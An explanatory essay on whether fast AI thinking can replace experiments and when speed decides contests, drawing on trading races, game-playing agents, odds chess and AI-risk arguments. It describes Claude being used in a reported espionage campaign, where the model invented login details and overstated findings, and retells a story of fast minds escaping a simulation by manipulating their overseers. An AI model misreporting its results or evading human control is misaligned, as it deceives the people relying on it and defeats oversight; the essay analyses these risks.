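### Can thought replace experiments?

Amdahl's law treats the experiments in a project as fixed. If more thought can make up for fewer experiments, speed is worth much more. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a common formula, multiplying the amount of thinking by *s* without adding any experiments multiplies the total research effort by

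((1 − *p*) + *p* × *s*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

where *p* is the weight of thinking at the start. With σ = 0.5, both exponents are −1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. The effect of a thousandfold increase in thinking depends enormously on σ:

| Elasticity (σ) | Research effort if thinking has a weight of 50% | If it has a weight of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (thought can't replace experiments at all) | unchanged | unchanged |
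| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 2 times | 3.3 times |
| 1 | 32 times | 126 times |
| 2.58 | 330 times | 560 times |

(The figures for σ = 0 and σ = 1 are the formula's limits as σ approaches those values.) Research effort has a ceiling when σ is below 1, however much thinking a laboratory does, but not when σ is 1 or above.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that σ is 1 for technological research in general and gives thinking a weight of about 0.7, because labour accounts for around 70% of spending on research and development in the United States. A thousandfold increase in thinking would then raise research effort 126-fold, whereas Amdahl's law with the same weight would give a 3.3-fold increase. The choice of formula affects the result far more than the exact weight does. Spending on labour is an imperfect measure of thinking, since researchers are paid for physical work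 too.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ for AI research. They collected 27 observations, one per company per year, on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more computing per researcher, computing and researchers are good substitutes.

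They estimated 2.58 when they counted computing power directly. When they instead counted the experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Computing had become cheaper, but the largest models had grown so much that each full-sized experiment cost more. The first estimate implies that fast thinking could largely replace computing power, while the second implies that it could hardly replace these experiments at all.

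Neither estimate deserves much confidence. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different figure for OpenAI that year, with experiments taking 90% of the computing for research and development and final training runs only 10%. The two figures may rest on different definitions of research. But assuming a fixed ratio especially weakens the second estimate, because it implies that the number of full-sized experiments never changed.

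Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size gives a reliable answer, a company can run a thousand times as many with the same computing power. Whitfill and Wu show that this doesn't change their conclusion as long as the benefit stays constant. The conclusion may not hold for a fast thinker that became steadily better at drawing conclusions from small experiments, and such improvement is probably the most promising way for thought to replace computing power.

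*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI systems can take over the thinking that people do in AI research, but leaves shortages of computing power for experiments to future work.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether improvements in AI could keep accelerating by themselves. Better models make research more productive, and the research produces better algorithms, which produce better models. They multiply the strengths of the links in this loop. If the product is more than 1, each improvement leads to a larger one and progress accelerates even without more people or chips, but if it is less than 1, the effect of each improvement fades.

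The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many AI tests into one score. One analysis uses existing estimates to calculate that AI progress would become self-sustaining if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Its rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents appeared is about 9% per point, or about 60% of that threshold. The gain has been rising, and the analysis doesn't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. The estimate measures the benefit of more capable models, which may be faster, better or both, so it can't show how much speed contributes.

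A chip that is running an AI researcher can't run an experiment at the same time. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If companies keep moving chips from experiments to thinking, experiments may become the limit on how fast research proceeds.

Amdahl's law also applies to the algorithms that the researchers improve. Suppose a training run has two necessary parts that each use half of the computing, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced that part's computing to nothing, the run would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to produce "growth spurts", which stall when the other part becomes the limit and resume if AI learns to improve it too.

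They propose measuring the trade-off directly with an experiment, in which an AI company could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so they also suggest asking research managers how much more they could achieve with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

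## When does the faster side win a contest?

A research project that finishes a month late usually keeps most of its value, but a much shorter delay can lose a contest because an opponent may act first. If two people know the answer to a quiz question, the one who presses the buzzer first gets the points, even if the other knows far more about the subject.

### People in slow motion

In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch explains the danger of fast AI systems with a slow-motion film of a train pulling into a station, in which the people hardly move. He asks the viewer to imagine a year in which AI systems all over the world decide and act 10 million times faster than people. The systems would have 10 million years of their own time, and people would seem to them like plants or rocks. Critch has tried the argument on about 30 people, half of whom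 saw the film. He finds it more persuasive than a story about a particular disaster, because listeners respond to a story by thinking of a way to prevent that disaster.

The argument works best for reaction time. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to something they see. A mind 10 million times faster would have the equivalent of 29 days to think before the person reacted, so nobody could interrupt anything it finished in that time. But the 10 million figure comes from comparing transistors with brain cells, which is a poor guide to the speed of thought. One commenter on the post thinks a hundredfold advantage is more plausible and that the argument still mostly works. At that speed, the mind would have the equivalent of 25 seconds. A language model that writes 50 tokens a second would produce about 12 tokens, or nine words, in a quarter of a second.

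A fast mind also can't move objects as quickly as it thinks. Another commenter points out that the energy needed to move something rises with the square of its speed, so a drone flying a hundred times faster would need at least 10,000 times the energy. A fast mind would therefore have its greatest advantage when it can act by sending a message or running a program.

Critch acknowledges that speed alone isn't sufficient, and a well-known story about fast minds also relies on more than speed. In Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message*, the people of Earth receive pictures encoded in flickering stars and work out that they live in a simulation run by slow aliens. They learn the aliens' psychology, break into their computer network and trick one of them into mixing chemicals that build tiny machines. This takes three days for the aliens but half a billion years on Earth, so the people think about 60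 billion times faster.

But Yudkowsky also gives the people of Earth an average IQ of 140 and makes potential Einsteins a thousand times as common as today. The aliens, besides being slow, are not very bright and suspect nothing. The story therefore can't show what speed would achieve without superior intelligence. Yudkowsky's stated moral is instead that even Einstein extracted far less from his data than was possible.

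### A race of ten microseconds

Stock markets provide some of the best measurements of contests that speed alone decides. High-frequency traders are firms whose computers buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. Suppose one firm is offering shares at £10.00 when a jump in a related price in Chicago makes them worth £10.02. Other firms try to buy at the old price while the seller tries to cancel the offer. The exchange processes their messages one at a time, usually in the order they arrive. Every firm's program is written to respond correctly, so the fastest one wins.

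Ordinary trading records leave out the losers of these races, because an order that arrives too late changes nothing. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015, including the failed attempts. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by only 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person's reaction time is at least 25,000 times as long. Light travels 1.5 to 3 kilometres within the winning margin, which helps explain why firms rent space next to exchanges and even on their roofs.

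Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the exchange, had about one race a minute, and races made up about 22% of the trading volume in those shares. The average race was worth about £2, and around a fifth of races would have lost the winner money a second later. Yet Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

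Six firms won 82% of the races, mostly at the expense of slower traders. They also accounted for 87% of the race losses, because they were usually racing one another. Speed gave them a large advantage over other traders but no secure lead over one another. In about 4% of races, a message that arrived slightly later won because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

The prize exists only because of the exchange's rules. An exchange could instead collect orders for a short interval and match them all together, a system called frequent batch auctions. A lead of ten microseconds would then rarely matter. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that removing the races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%, measured by the gap between buying and selling prices.

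### Reaction time in video games

A video game player has to judge a changing situation rather than react to simple signals as traders' programs do. In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) trained an AI agent to play a fighting game in which players try to knock each other off a stage. The agent chose an action every thirtieth of a second, much faster than a person can react. In its reported games against ten professionals ranked between 16th and 70th, it scored 65 knockouts and was knocked out 36 times.

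One player beat the agent by crouching at the edge of the stage. The agent didn't attack and eventually fell off the other side. Its quick reactions didn't help. It had trained only against copies of itself, so it had probably never encountered this tactic.

A year later, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018), in *At Human Speed*, tested how such agents perform without quick reactions by adding a delay between when an agent chose an action and when it took effect. Against the game's built-in opponent, performance fell sharply as they raised the delay from zero to a quarter of a second. Scores also fell in five of six older Atari games, with mixed results in the sixth.

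A delayed agent has to choose a move without knowing what the situation will be when the move takes effect. People have the same problem when they catch a ball, and they solve it by anticipating where the ball will be. Firoiu and colleagues therefore gave some agents a network that predicted the state of the game at the end of the delay. They tested the agents against Professor Pro, the best player in the United Kingdom and 41st in the world:

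| Delay in milliseconds | Could the agent predict? | Days of training | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | No | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 200 | Yes | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 233 | Yes | 10 | 2 | 5 |

Better thinking seems to have made up for some of the lost speed, although 21 games against one player are too few to show how much. Prediction also takes computing time. At a delay of 300 milliseconds, the network had to predict so many steps that the agent could no longer keep up with the game.

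StarCraft II, a war game in which players build bases and command armies, requires more planning. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, five games to nil each. DeepMind said AlphaStar had played at roughly human speed. In one game against MaNa, it averaged 180 actions a minute and he averaged 270.

*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) reports that MaNa's fastest bursts consisted mostly of switching back and forth between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar's came in battle, where every action counted. Professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute in battle, while AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but that this is hard to prove. In a comment on the LessWrong copy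 of the article, a former semi-professional player objected that skill at StarCraft consists of working out the right actions very fast, so nobody can separate skill from speed.

DeepMind then limited the program's speed more strictly. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues explain in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the game was designed with human physical limits in mind, and that removing those limits changes the nature of the game. They allowed AlphaStar at most 22 actions in any five seconds, so it had to prioritize. It took about a tenth of a second to react and usually observed the game only about three times a second. Under these limits, it still outranked 99.8% of ranked human players.

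When Vinyals and colleagues varied the limit on their StarCraft program's actions in training experiments, lowering it made the program much weaker, but raising it also made the program weaker. They suspect that with the higher limit, the program spent its practice perfecting its control of individual units instead of learning a variety of strategies. Speed had also not been enough to make earlier StarCraft programs competitive. They could take tens of thousands of actions a minute, but none had beaten a professional or even a strong amateur.

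### An espionage campaign at several requests a second

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that attackers were using its model Claude to break into other organisations' computer systems. It blames a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

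At its busiest, the model made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported thousands per second and corrected the figure the next day. The corrected rate is hundreds of times lower but still far too fast for human hackers to match.

The model also made mistakes that a competent hacker would probably have avoided. It sometimes invented login details, or claimed to have found secret information that was in fact public. Checking such claims takes up some of the time the model saved. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to attacks that run without people.

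Speed helped the attackers mainly because the defenders took longer to respond. After noticing the activity, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent and closed accounts as it found them. A system that acts several times a second can do a lot in ten days. But Anthropic's investigators also had a fast tool, Claude, which they used to analyse the data.

### Playing without a rook

Chess at odds, in which the stronger player starts without a piece, shows whether better thinking can make up for fewer resources. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon, playing with an extra knight, beat Komodo, a leading chess engine, by five games to one. Leela Chess Zero, an engine based on AlphaZero's methods, has since done much better. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* describes its matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess. The piece values come from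 Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024).

| Piece Leela gave up | Approximate value in points | Type of game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 3.0 | Blitz (a few minutes each) | Leela won 14–2 |
| Rook | 4.6 | Blitz | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen | 9.0 | Bullet (even faster) | Drawn |

Better thinking can therefore make up for a large material disadvantage, at least in fast games. The rows are only roughly comparable, partly because the engine ran on better hardware in the rook match than before.

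Much of the improvement came from training. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, contributor Kolby Mcgowan explains that Leela's networks learn which positions people find difficult by playing a piece down against a network that imitates human players. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who writes about chess engines, says that when an engine plays at odds, finding the best moves matters much less than keeping the game tense. An engine that always played the objectively best move might exchange pieces and lose slowly.

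Time pressure also helps Leela. At a 2025 tournament in Jerusalem, players who started a rook ahead won only when their accuracy score was at least 97%, and some lost with scores of 90 to 92%. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) attributes the decisive mistakes to complicated positions or lack of time. In slower games, with 20 minutes per game plus five seconds per move, one anonymous grandmaster with an extra knight lost only 4.5–5.5. But nobody had managed an even score at those odds at any speed by December 2024, according to the announcement of *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*.

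These results depend on people playing without help. Near-perfect play wins with an extra rook, so a player who had that advantage and could consult an ordinary chess engine on a phone would almost certainly beat Leela. Skill also can't overcome every handicap, since a player left with only a king can't checkmate anyone.

### What the slower side can do

People can use fast tools too, as in the phone example, and this is the simplest reply to the claim that speed decides contests. But Gwern points out that a person working with fast software soon becomes the slowest part of the process. Commenters on Critch's post discuss a military drone that needs an operator's permission to fire. Suppose its computer takes a hundredth of a second to identify a target and the operator takes five seconds to approve. By Amdahl's law, a computer a thousand times faster would save almost no time, while removing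 the operator would make the whole process about 500 times faster.

An army that expects to face such drones will therefore be tempted to remove its own operators, and then nobody can stop a mistaken attack. One compromise is for people to make their decisions in advance, as trading firms do when programmers write rules that a machine later applies in microseconds. This works well for predictable events, but a rule can fail badly in a situation the programmers didn't foresee.

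Fast systems will often have to compete with other fast systems, as the six trading firms do. This competition protects people only if some of those systems are on their side. A trading firm that loses a race by a few microseconds can win the next one a minute later. Competition offers less protection in a one-time contest such as a war, because the losing country may not get a second chance.

People can also prepare defences before a contest begins, and a good lock works however slowly its owner reacts. In *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, a chess player describes defeating Leela with an opening line about 250 years old. Moves learned beforehand take no time to find during the game. But a fast attacker can prepare too, and may need only one weakness that the defenders missed. Extra speed lets it examine more possible weaknesses, though this stops helping once the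 defenders have fixed every weakness it can recognise.

A final reply is that wars, elections and business rivalries can last for years, which gives the slower side time to notice what is happening, copy its opponent's methods and bring in more people. A commenter on Critch's post responds by imagining a war in which one side gets only four days to think each year, a disadvantage of about a hundredfold that even a perfectly secure meeting room would do little to offset.

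The example is convincing for wars that require constant decisions, but less so if both sides spend most of the year waiting for the same slow events. If a weapons factory takes a year to build, four days may be enough to decide where to put it. Persuasion also involves waiting. A fast system could talk to thousands of people at once and consider every sentence carefully without a noticeable pause, but its listeners would still take their usual time to make up their minds and act.

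### Four conditions

Speed is most likely to decide a contest when the faster side is competent enough, learns quickly whether its actions worked, gains a lot by being first, and has no equally fast opponent. The first two conditions can be quantified.

Suppose two firms are racing to patent a glue that sticks to wet metal. Each firm tests one recipe after another until it finds one that works. The slow firm needs ten minutes to think of a recipe, and 1% of its recipes work. The fast firm uses an AI system that thinks a hundred times faster. If it tests *s* recipes for each one the slow firm tests, and a recipe works with probability *p* for the fast firm and *q* for the slow one, the fast firm's chance of winning is about

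*s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *q*)

| Share of the fast firm's recipes that work | Chance of winning if a test is instant | Chance of winning if a test takes an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 10% |
| 1% (as good as the slow firm's) | 99% | 54% |

If tests are instant, the fast firm can win most races even if its recipes are only a tenth as good. Its speed hardly matters when each test takes an hour, because it then needs 60 minutes per recipe and the slow firm needs 70. The fast firm could test many recipes at once, but its advantage would then come from the size of its laboratory as well as its faster thinking.

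The patent makes being first valuable. Without it, both firms could sell their glue, and the slower one might miss only a few weeks of sales. If ten other firms bought the same AI system, each of the eleven would win about one race in eleven. The slow firm could be one of the ten buyers, so the fast firm's advantage would be decisive only if the system was not for sale or the race ended before anyone else could buy it.
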